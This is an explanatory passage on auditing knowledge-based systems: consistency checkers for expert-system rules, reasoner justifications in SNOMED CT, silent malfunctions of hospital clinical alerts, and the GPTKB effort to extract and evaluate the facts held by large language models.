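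Rules 600 and 69 are both normal rules, so their disagreement in row C6 is a real conflict. Suppose the patient's previous dose was 200 and it should be halved because of low blood counts. Rule 600 gives 200 and Rule 69 gives 100, so the patient's dose would depend on which rule ONCOCIN tried first. The checker can't determine which rule is wrong. Rule 600 looks more suspicious, because it gives a patient with low counts the same dose that Rule 82 gives a patient with good ones. Someone may have entered "no" instead of "yes".

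The checker drafts each missing rule in English. The draft for row C4 lists the three conditions and ends "Conclude that the current attenuated dose is...", leaving the dose for an expert to fill in. Both gaps concern patients with low counts who are past their first cycle after radiation. Shortliffe and colleagues print a general default, Rule 78, which reduces the previous dose of any drug when the counts are low. This rule would fill both gaps. Either ONCOCIN didn't contain Rule 78 when the checker ran or the checker overlooked it, but it isn't clear from the two papers which happened.

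The team ran the checker regularly while building the knowledge base. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a 1984 version of the paper, reports that the checker found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies came from rules with the wrong context, which put them in the wrong table. One proposed rule made no medical sense, and discussing it led the team to see that several yes/no conditions were alternative values of a single condition. The specialists also found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. The paper gives no count of the errors found, so it's hard to judge how many the checker missed.

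### Where the tables fall short

Every extra yes/no condition doubles the number of rows. Ten conditions make 1,024 rows, and 30 make 1,073,741,824. ONCOCIN avoided this problem because its contexts split the rules into small groups. Other knowledge bases are harder to divide. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, mention two of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules determined the same quantity and would have gone in one table. They also describe a knowledge base of only 144 rules with 49 conditions of three values each. A full table would need 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³, which a computer filling in a million rows a second would take more than seven billion years to complete.

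Some rows describe patients who can't exist, such as the pregnant men and alcoholic infants that Suwa and colleagues mention. The checker reports every combination without a rule as a gap, so an expert has to dismiss the impossible ones. The team planned to let experts record the reason, so that later tables could leave such rows out.

A more serious limitation is that the table compares rules only with each other. If someone had typed 2,500 instead of 250 in Rule 80, row C1 would still contain one normal rule and one default, and the checker would report nothing. The table's columns also come from the rules, so if no rule for cytoxan mentions kidney function, the table has no column for it, and the checker would miss the omission even if all eight rows were filled.

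A fault that the checker reports may have a different cause from the one its label suggests. Preece and colleagues call such findings anomalies, meaning symptoms of probable errors. For instance, a rule can look redundant because whoever wrote it left out a condition that would have set it apart. Deleting the rule would clear the reported fault but lose the knowledge the rule was meant to record.

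### CHECK and longer chains of rules

Engineers at the aerospace company Lockheed extended the method in a program called CHECK. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, added several new tests to those for conflict, redundancy and subsumption:

- **Circular chains:** a series of rules leads back to its own starting point, as MYCIN's Rule 112 would have done.
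- **Unnecessary conditions:** one rule suggests paracetamol if the customer has a fever and an otherwise identical rule suggests it if the customer doesn't, so the fever makes no difference.
- **Unreferenced values:** a value is on the list of permitted ones, but no rule uses it.
- **Illegal values:** a rule tests for a value that isn't on the list, such as a misspelt drug.
- **Dead ends:** a rule needs a fact that no other rule can supply and that the program can't get from the user.
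- **Unreachable conclusions:** a rule draws a conclusion that no other rule uses and that isn't one of the program's final answers.

The test for unreferenced values would help detect the pharmacy's missing rule about apixaban, but only if someone had put apixaban on the list of permitted medicines.

CHECK compares rules in pairs, so 500 rules need 500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 comparisons. That's a modest job for a computer, partly because CHECK looks only for individual values that no rule covers, and not for missing combinations of values. Nguyen and colleagues say they analysed a wide variety of knowledge bases with it, but Preece and colleagues found no worked example from a real knowledge base in the papers about CHECK.

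Neither program looked for conflicts that arise through a chain of several rules. The pharmacy rules can produce such a conflict once they include the extra rule that suggests aspirin for a fever. Suppose a feverish customer with liver disease takes warfarin and wants a painkiller. Rules 1 and 2 lead to "aspirin is unsuitable", while the fever rule leads to "suggest aspirin". The liver disease stops Rule 3 from offering paracetamol. ONCOCIN's checker would miss the conflict over aspirin because it would put the two conclusions in separate tables, one for a drug's suitability and one for the recommendation, and never compare them.

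Later programs handled this by tracing each conclusion back to the sets of starting facts that can produce it. An engineer declares which conclusions must never occur together, and the program looks for a set of facts that yields both. One such program, KB-Reducer from AT&T Bell Laboratories, took ten hours to check 570 rules.

Preece's own group wrote another, called COVER, that also looks for missing rules. It combines only conditions that seem relevant to each other based on existing rules, and it starts with the smallest combinations. For example, if no rule covers customers who don't teach, COVER reports that once and skips every larger combination that includes that condition. It generated only about 11,000 combinations for the knowledge base with 49 conditions, but it won't look for a gap that involves two conditions nobody has yet thought to connect.

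### A description-logic reasoner at work on SNOMED CT

Hospitals in over 80 countries use SNOMED CT, a terminology that gives each medical concept its own identifier, names and relationships to other concepts. Decision-support programs draw on it, so an error in it can spread to their advice. The December 2025 edition has more than 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*).

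People write only some of these relationships, and a program called a reasoner infers the rest from the written definitions, much as an inference engine does with rules. The definitions are in a description logic, a formal language restricted enough that a computer can work out which concepts fall under which others, completely and in a reasonable time. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification* describes the files in which the organisation publishes the definitions.

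One definition, in a simplified version by Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, looks like this:

AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure

The symbol ≡ means "is the same as", ⊓ means "and", and ∃site means "has a site that is a". So an amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure. Here "structure" means a body part or any piece of it, so a hand structure can be the whole hand, a finger or a knuckle.

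From such definitions, the January 2005 release of SNOMED CT concluded that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. In the simplified version, four statements produce this conclusion:

1. An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
2. An amputation of a hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
3. Every finger structure is a part of the hand.
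4. Every part of the hand is a hand structure.

Statements 3 and 4 imply that every finger structure is a hand structure. Under statement 1, the site of a finger amputation is therefore a hand structure, which is all statement 2 requires for a hand amputation. A researcher who searched hospital records for patients who had lost a hand would also get those who had lost a finger.

These four statements are a justification, meaning that together they yield the conclusion but would not if any one were removed. A justification narrows the search, but an auditor still has to decide which statement to change. Removing statement 3 would block the wrong conclusion, but it would also block the correct one that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. The mistake is in statements 1 and 2. If they named the entire finger and the entire hand, the reasoner would no longer conclude that amputating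 a finger is amputating the hand, and it would still classify finger injuries correctly.

### Finding the statements behind a conclusion

The real release had 379,704 statements, and six of them caused the error. The simplest way to find them is to remove one statement at a time, use the reasoner to check whether the conclusion still follows, and put the statement back if it doesn't. The statements left at the end form a justification. When Baader and Suntisrivaraporn tried this, the program hadn't finished after 24 hours. A method that discards half the statements at a time, where possible, took 26 minutes.

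The new method first collects the statements that could matter. It starts from "amputation of finger", adds the statements that define it, then adds the statements that define the concepts mentioned in those, and so on. This left 57 statements, and the halving method found the six among them in half a second.

They repeated the exercise for 27,477 of the more than five million conclusions in the release. A justification took about a second to find and contained seven statements on average, with a maximum of 36. A person can easily read seven statements, but not 379,704. Only one justification existed for 68% of the conclusions. The rest had at least two, so if an editor repaired one, the conclusion would still follow from another. An auditor therefore needs all the justifications to be sure that a correction works. *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* later reported the first computation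 of every justification for every such conclusion in SNOMED CT.

All this begins with a conclusion that somebody already suspects. The reasoner couldn't have flagged the error about the finger, because the logic that Baader and Suntisrivaraporn describe has no way to write "not". Nobody can use it to state that losing a finger isn't losing a hand, and the terminology can't contradict itself. Of the faults that ONCOCIN's checker looked for, conflict is the only certain error, and it can't occur here. Auditors have to look for false conclusions and missing ones.

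### Fifty-eight scans in the Canadian edition

SNOMED International runs over 200 scripts that test whether each release follows its technical rules. Its editors also withdraw faulty concepts and usually record why. Lee and colleagues report that by December 2025 the editors had withdrawn 38,888 concepts as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous, but only 2,545 for technical errors. These figures exclude corrections to concepts still in use. For example, SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT August 2025 International Edition* (2025) reports that editors revised about 53 concepts in the hierarchy of decompression procedures, partly because they had modelled operations on the spine inconsistently.

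Lee and colleagues also audited a small part of the terminology by hand. Dennis Lee, who has over ten years' experience with such work, examined 58 concepts for computed tomography scans that Canada had added to the international edition, along with their 174 names and 495 relationships. He found at least one possible problem in 38 of the 58. One concept was a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and cervical spine with contrast, a substance that makes tissues show up better. Three of the four groups of relationships in its definition left out the contrast. The concept also sat under a general scan of the abdomen, pelvis and spine, although a more specific parent "with contrast" existed. The omission may well explain the misplacement, since a reasoner can't take account of contrast where the definition leaves it out.

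Twenty-eight concepts had the wrong label for telling the reasoner whether a definition is complete. Some had full definitions but were labeled "primitive", which means that the definition gives only part of the meaning. A reasoner won't use a primitive concept's definition to place other concepts under it, so a wrong label can silently remove correct conclusions.

The figure of 38 out of 58 can't be generalised to SNOMED CT as a whole, because the concepts all came from one specialised part of a national extension and one person judged them. Lee and colleagues call the findings potential issues. To test whether reviewers would classify problems in the same way, Lee wrote descriptions of ten, and his two co-authors classified them independently. All three agreed on six. When a complete definition was labelled "primitive", one called the label incorrect, another called it inconsistent with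 similar concepts, and the third called it a breach of the editorial guidelines. After discussion, they agreed to classify it as a breach of the guidelines.

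## Hospital alerts in Boston: readable rules that failed unnoticed

ONCOCIN's checker and its successors looked for faults inside a set of rules, but at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, readable rules failed for reasons that mostly lay outside them. The hospital had built its own outpatient record system, with 201 active alerts. Each alert was a rule that checked the patient's record and could put a reminder on the doctor's screen. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four cases in which alerts did not work as their designers intended or expected. They had the source code and the logs, and could question the people who built the system.

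### A new number for an old drug

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid gland. One alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In February 2013, Adam Wright chose this alert as an example while demonstrating the record system, but it failed to appear for several test patients who met both conditions.

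The rule recognised amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009, someone changed the drug's code to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients got the new code, but the alert wasn't due until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, alerts slowly became less frequent as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started. Staff corrected the rule the day after the demonstration.

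The rule's medical reasoning was sound throughout. An auditor could have found the mistake only by comparing code 40 with the hospital's current drug list.

To estimate how many alerts were missing, Wright and colleagues fitted a linear model to the days when the alert worked properly. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this:

expected alerts per day = a + b × date + c × weekend

Here "weekend" is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days. b accounts for gradual growth in alerts over the years, and c for fewer alerts on weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the faulty period, but the log contained only 23,519, which leaves 9,774 missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can set off the same alert many times. The estimate assumes the trend would have continued in a straight line for more than three years.

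### Two stray conditions and two bad logs

The team then graphed the daily firings of each of the 201 alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. One immediately stood out. It was for an alert that suggested a lead test for children aged 23 to 29 months with no result from the previous six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The alert's firings dropped abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four continued as usual.

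The cause was hard to find. The hospital required its knowledge engineers, the staff who maintained the rules, to record every edit and the reason for it in a separate database, but that database listed no change to the lead rule since 2006. While reading the source code, the team discovered that the record system also kept an automatic log of edits, which few people knew about. The log contained several edits from around when the alert stopped and restarted, but a software fault had garbled it, so the team couldn't determine the order or dates of the edits.

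The team eventually had old backup tapes restored and compared versions of the rule. Someone had added two conditions, one on the patient's sex and one on smoking status, without filling in the values to match. The rule didn't specify what a blank value meant, and the software treated such a condition as false, so the rule could never fire. Someone later removed both conditions, again without recording it.

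The model estimates a loss of 176,708 alerts over 850 days. Anyone who read the rule during that time might well have questioned it, because it checked whether a two-year-old smoked. But no one had a reason to read it, since the official record showed no recent edits. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer opened the wrong rule. If so, testing would have covered only the rule the engineer meant to change.

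### Too many alerts

The other two malfunctions produced extra alerts. In one, during a software upgrade, programmers tidied up the code that processed reminders and added a command to stop variables in one part of the program from clashing with variables of the same name in another. The rules themselves stayed the same, and the programmers didn't intend to change how reminders worked. The hospital considered the upgrade low-risk. Afterwards, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test. Across the whole system, about 1.24 million alerts fired, compared with the roughly 381,000 the model predicted.

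The last case involved an alert for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to prevent blood clots. For easier maintenance, the rule referred to classes of drugs, and an outside service determined which drugs belonged to each class. After a server restarted, a database problem caused this service to report that the antiplatelet classes were empty. The alert then fired for patients with the disease even if they already took aspirin. Users complained almost at once, but the teams needed several weeks to find and fix the cause.

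| Alert | Duration of the fault | Estimated error | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | Over three years | 9,774 missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test at age two | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Review of graphs, after the alert had resumed |
| All alerts, after the upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Complaints from users |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Complaints from users |

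The two faults that suppressed reminders lasted far longer than the two that triggered wrong alerts. A wrong alert interrupts a doctor, who can complain about it, but a doctor who doesn't get a reminder usually can't know that one was due.

A broken reference can suppress an alert or trigger false ones, depending on how the rule uses it. The amiodarone rule required a drug to be present, so the alert stopped appearing when the software failed to recognise the drug. The antiplatelet rule required a drug to be absent, so the same kind of failure triggered false alerts.

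### Lists that update themselves

Defining alerts by drug class spares engineers from updating every code by hand, and would have prevented the amiodarone fault. But automatic updates can introduce errors. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert for smokers who were not receiving treatment to help them quit. The alert relied on a list of ingredients that included varenicline, then available only as a tablet for people giving up smoking. In 2021, American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the hospital's drug database, the software added it to the list automatically. Smokers who used the spray then counted as being in treatment, so the alert no longer appeared for them. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray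 and checking the list.

### How common the problem is

Wright and colleagues also sent a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of clinical software at American hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the sites, and reviews of performance reports at only six. None was totally confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

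AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a summary on a US government patient safety website, concludes that "nearly all health systems" have such problems. A sample of 29 volunteers can't establish that, and Wright and colleagues call the sample nonrepresentative. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more inclined to answer, but respondents could report only malfunctions that someone had noticed.

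A later paper, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), gives a better idea of the range of faults, though not of how often they occur. It collects 68 cases from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial record systems. In 33 cases an alert fired when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. The rest mostly involved the wrong text or a wrong suggestion. Users reported 37 of the 68 cases, and they mainly notice unwanted alerts, so the true share of alerts that fail to fire is probably higher.

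One hospital in the collection used an outside service to check whether the scans doctors ordered were appropriate. A connection fault cut off the results for four days, and nobody complained. The hospital found out only because an automatic monitor detected that the rule had dropped from over 1,000 firings a day to none.

### Watching the firing rate

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, applied the same idea at a hospital in Oregon. An expert examined five years of graphs for 226 rules and picked out 21 with odd patterns. Four were malfunctions and eight reflected legitimate changes. The team could not explain the other nine, partly because the record system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever someone edited it.

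Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before. One affected a flu vaccination reminder, which staff switched off after each flu season. In two years nobody switched it back on, because the analyst who normally did so was on leave. Another affected an alert that checked whether cancer patients had a recent height measurement, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses. The alert applied to a single department and stopped working when that department became inactive in the software. Departments in the record system exist mainly for billing and scheduling, so one can disappear there with almost no visible change in the clinic.

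Kassakian and colleagues also tried control charts, a statistical method from manufacturing. These use the average count and its usual variation to flag unusual results, such as a count more than three standard deviations from the average or eight counts in a row on the same side of it. Only 154 of the rules had a steady enough history for this. Among those, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that the expert had considered suspicious and 44 that the expert had considered normal. These figures measure agreement with the expert, so they don't show how many malfunctions both the charts and the expert missed. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) later evaluated six statistical models for the task in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*.

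All these methods detect changes in an alert's behaviour. In 37 of the 68 cases in the later collection, the rule was wrong from the day it went live, so its graph may have looked steady. Someone has to read patients' records or users' comments to find such faults. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in one alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, and the researchers traced the causes mainly through doctors' feedback and reviews of patients' charts.

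### Regression tests and version histories

After the Boston investigation, Wright and colleagues recommended regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. A hospital could keep a set of invented patient records, list the alerts each should trigger, and run the records through the rules after every edit or major upgrade. A test record for a two-year-old without a lead test would have exposed the stray conditions on the day someone added them.

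The amiodarone fault would have been harder to catch. An invented patient from before November 2009 would presumably have had code 40, like the real patients of that time, and would have passed the test every time. To catch the fault, the test would have needed a patient whose prescription was entered after the change.

Wright and colleagues wanted the tests run in the live system, since a rule can work in a test copy and fail when staff move it across. Some hospitals don't allow this. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* mentions a policy against creating artificial patients in the live record. Kassakian and colleagues add that other parts of a record system change too often for staff to retest the rules every time.

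Testers can also compare the software's results for real patients with their own calculations. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes such a check before a clinical trial that used an algorithm to sort patients into four groups. In four of 25 cases, vital signs were missing and the record system had silently filled in zeros, so the algorithm classified the patients anyway. The researchers added rules to exclude patients with missing values, and the algorithm then handled the next 25 cases correctly.

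A proper version history would have saved the Boston team from searching through backup tapes. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes a Korean system for checking diagnosis codes. The system stores each revised rule as a new version and keeps the old one, so an auditor can look up the criteria that applied to an earlier case.

Few hospitals are likely to do all of this. Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarises a study in which experts recommended 47 practices, and describes the full set as an ideal that some organisations lack the money and staff to achieve.

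### The Mayo Clinic and the end of universal masking

An alert can also become a nuisance when its logic and codes are correct. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals between January and June 2023. They looked for alerts that staff often overrode, meaning dismissed without accepting or acknowledging them. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The override rate was steady for eight of them and had risen sharply for the other three.

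One of the three alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no logical error in its triggers and no change to the live version. Interviews with clinical staff suggested other causes. Around that time, the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring masks everywhere and begun requiring them only around high-risk patients. The alert was also originally a tool for infection-control administrators and was later extended to bedside nurses, who felt that this kind of surveillance wasn't their job. Many of the nurses at that site were new.

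The evidence for these causes is the timing and the interviews, so it's hard to tell how much the masking policy contributed. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended limiting the alert to the administrators and stopping it from interrupting anyone.

They count any undesired output as a malfunction. Kassakian and colleagues used a narrower definition, which excluded changes in firing that correctly reflected changes in the hospital's patients or practices. By that standard, the isolation alert may have been working properly. An auditor would still want to know about it, because a warning that nurses routinely dismiss offers patients little protection.

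A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean an alert is faulty. Several of the eight steady alerts existed to satisfy regulations, so the hospital had to keep them however often staff dismissed them. Reviewing overrides is also a poor way to find silent failures like the one in Boston's lead alert, because staff can't override a reminder that never appears.

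## GPTKB: writing out the facts a language model holds

The investigators in Boston could open an alert's rule and see that it checked whether a two-year-old smoked, but a language model has no comparable file of facts to open. A team from Dresden, Saarbrücken and Tübingen tried to create one by prompting a model for facts and writing down its answers. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the resulting knowledge base, GPTKB. Anyone can search GPTKB online or download it.

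### Fill-in-the-blank tests

Treating a language model as a knowledge base goes back to the LAMA test, which Petroni and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They took facts from existing collections, turned each into a sentence with a missing word, and had the model rank every word in a fixed vocabulary by how likely it was to fill the gap. A model scored well if it ranked the correct word near the top.

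A model's LAMA score depended on how the test sentence was worded. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Obama is a ___ by profession". A model that fails on this awkward sentence might succeed with "Obama worked as a ___". Since there is usually another way to ask, *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. The format also worked poorly for some facts. Most tests of this kind accepted only single-token answers, as *Prompting as Probing* (2022) points out, and some blanks have several good answers. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) gives the example "birds have ___", where both "legs" and "eyes" are right.

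Today's models follow instructions, so researchers usually ask them questions directly. But a prepared set of questions covers only the facts its writers thought to ask about. To find other facts as well, Hu and colleagues used each answer to generate the next questions.

### A crawl that starts with Vannevar Bush

GPTKB stores facts as statements with three parts, a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). Bush was an American engineer who anticipated hyperlinks in an essay of 1945, and the team chose him as the starting point in his honour. The procedure works like this:

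1. Ask the model for every fact it knows about the subject, as a list of statements.
2. Ask the same model which objects in those statements are named entities, such as people, places or organisations. MIT is one, but a date isn't.
3. Put each new entity in a queue and ask about it in the same way.
4. When the crawl ends, merge different names for the same thing.

The third step makes the crawl spread quickly. From Bush, it reached MIT in one hop, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The second step keeps the crawl from drifting into translations and other facts about words, as it did in early attempts without a good filter.

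Merging duplicates is hard because the model doesn't use a fixed vocabulary. It produced 788,000 different names for relations, including "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA". A program compared the names' embeddings and merged rarer names into similar, more common ones, which left 567,000. For people, it compared entries with the same date of birth and merged a pair if their names were similar and at least 30% of their statements were identical. This is meant to catch duplicates such as John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy.

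The team asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, about 5.8 million entities. They got non-empty answers for 2.9 million of them, totaling 101 million statements. The crawl took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

Hu and colleagues could not check all 101 million statements by hand, so they sampled 1,000. For each one, they searched the web for the subject and object and gave the top five snippets to another language model, which judged whether the snippets supported the statement. It rated 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. With so many rated only plausible, the real accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to over 90%.

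### One entry, and a river with two lengths

Here is most of the entry for Jorge Cham, who draws a comic strip about graduate students:

| Relation | Object |
|---|---|
| instanceOf | Person |
| almaMater | Georgia Institute of Technology |
| birthPlace | Panama |
| knownFor | PHD Comics |
| nationality | American |
| occupation | Cartoonist; Filmmaker; Writer |
| spouse | Tanya K. K. Cham |

Most of this is correct, but the model made up the spouse, and nothing in the entry distinguishes that claim from the others. In MYCIN, a reader could trace a conclusion back to a rule or to something the doctor had typed, whereas the only source for each line here is the model.

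The program removed duplicates only for people, so the river Elbe has at least five entries: "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe". Three of them give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. The difference is tiny, but the length depends on which name one looks up. An auditor who corrected one entry would leave the others unchanged, and correcting all five would change the list but not the model's weights.

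### A second crawl, with GPT-4.1

The team later repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, then one of the strongest models available. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this crawl produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities, cost $14,136 and took 18 days of computing. The automatic check of 1,000 statements rated 75.5% true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false. People also checked 100 statements and found 75% correct and 14% incorrect. They couldn't settle the rest, mostly because parts of the statements made no sense.

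In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined this version in detail and found that accuracy varied somewhat by subject, from 75.7% of statements true for places to 67.5% for sports. Politics had the highest share of false statements, at 27.3%, and none rated plausible, which they suggest reflects polarised political debate. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the political sample may have been tiny. Its figures of 72.7% true and 27.3% false are exactly what 8 and 3 statements out of 11 would give.

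Ghosh and colleagues also examined 50 statements that they couldn't confirm. In 32, the subject was real but the object was wrong. For example, GPTKB lists William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of a district in Ohio. Nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other nine had strange relations, such as a television series that "has method" tt0078588, which is its number in a film database. They think the program that merged relations probably caused these last nine errors. If so, the model may have given a sensible answer that the program then changed, so an auditor can't assume that an error in GPTKB came from the model.

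### Marriages recorded in one direction

If GPTKB lists Ann as Bob's spouse, it should also list Bob as Ann's. In the first version, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse statements (about 2.5%) had the matching reverse statement. In v1.5, 16% did. A rule-based assistant could add all the missing statements with the rule that if A is married to B, then B is married to A.

The gaps might have arisen because the crawl asked for facts in general and the model left out the marriage. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4.1 specifically for the missing spouse in each of 100 marriages. It gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and invented an answer in the rest. So a model can name a man's wife but make up a husband when asked about her. Earlier research had found the same weakness in models trained on a fact stated in only one direction.

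This is also why a fluent answer is weak evidence that the model has stored a fact. The model answered as readily about the 78 or so marriages it got wrong as about the nine it got right.

### Telling people and rivers apart

The latest version tries to identify which entity each name refers to during the crawl. When the model mentions Munich, the program has it choose between existing entries, such as the German city and the film, using their descriptions and the statement in which the name appeared. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. The answers came from GPT-5.1, according to *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026).

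In a manual check of samples of 100, 98% of merges between identical names and 91% of merges between different names were correct, so wrongly merging two different things is still the main fault. The website also records each decision. A user who clicks on "The Big Apple" can see the statement that led to the name, the candidates the program offered, and the model's choice of New York City.

This record shows how the list came about, but not how the network arrived at a fact or whether the fact is true. The paper on the construction method lists the lack of supporting references for individual statements as a limitation.

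The three versions look like a story of rapid improvement:

| | First version | v1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model questioned | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Rated true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Rated plausible | 61% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Rated false | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

Some of the improvement is probably real, since the models got better, but the checks changed as well. The automatic judge found almost three times as many falsehoods from GPT-4.1 as from GPT-4o-mini, probably because it rated many statements false in 2025 that it would have rated plausible in 2024. In 2026, the judge also received a description of each subject. Without the descriptions, the share rated true fell from 92.8% to 80%, not far above the share for v1.5.

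### What the list is evidence of

An entry in GPTKB records one model's answer to one prompt, and a different prompt may produce a different answer. According to the prompt for the first version, very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10. In the resulting knowledge base, 860,000 entities have exactly 10 statements and 66,000 have exactly 50. The model is very unlikely to hold exactly ten facts about each of 860,000 subjects, so the length of an entry probably depends heavily on the prompt.

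Even the same prompt can give different results. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It gave about 21 statements in each of 52 runs and about 38 in each of another 32. One run might therefore produce an entry almost twice as long as another.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated whole crawls on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and Germany's DAX 40 share index. They used GPT-4.1-mini and ran each crawl ten times. To compare two runs, they divided the number of entities found in both by the number found in either:

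similarity = entities in both runs ÷ entities in at least one run

For Babylon, the average was 0.33, which means that two runs of the same length share about half their entities. Allowing for slightly different names raised the share of entities with a match to 58%. Famous entities were more stable than obscure ones. The entry for the Celestial Bull appeared in only two of the ten runs.

An entity can be missing because the crawl never reached it. When Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities found in one run but not another, the main reason was that the other run had missed the entity that would have led there. In such cases the crawl never queried the model about the missing entity, so its absence doesn't show whether the model holds facts about it.

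Changing the language had a large effect on the results, while starting from a different entity or adding randomness to the model's choice of words made little difference. The Babylon crawl found 412 entities in Turkish and 11,759 in Italian, where it was still running after 96 hours. Giordano and Razniewski didn't test different wordings in the same language.

The results also depend on when a crawl stops. The team stopped the first two general crawls ten layers from Bush, while the crawls on Babylon typically needed about 20 layers to run out of new entities. But running a crawl longer doesn't always improve it. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, had listed about 440,000 entities for ancient Babylon after four days, against about 1,700 for GPT-4.1-mini. Llama's list included the central bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Another model kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian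 king, and each longer name counted as a new entity.

Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only statements that recur across several runs. For their published lists, they kept those that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This should remove many one-off inventions, but it won't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

Counting entries can also mislead. In GPTKB v1.5, statements that someone is female outnumber statements that someone is male by 1.16 to 1, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was wrong to say it knew of more men. But only about 22% of the entries for people give a gender. In the first version, the gender field also had more women than men, yet 47% of the first names were male and 37% female. The model may just mention gender more often for women.

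### Testing coverage on a known list

Measuring what a model leaves out is easier with a complete list to compare against. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) asks models to name every member of a limited set of facts and reports that this is difficult for models of various sizes and designs. It also asks questions that require reasoning over the same set. Models that could list more of the set didn't reliably do better on these questions, so a model that produces a long and accurate list may still fail to use those facts in its reasoning.

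A model may also fail to produce a fact because the fact was missing from its training data. *MAPLE* (2026) reduces this problem by using facts from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia and confirming that each one occurs in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public. If OLMo 2 then can't produce a fact, either it didn't learn the fact in training or the question didn't elicit it. Outsiders can't run this check on the OpenAI models behind GPTKB because their training data is secret.

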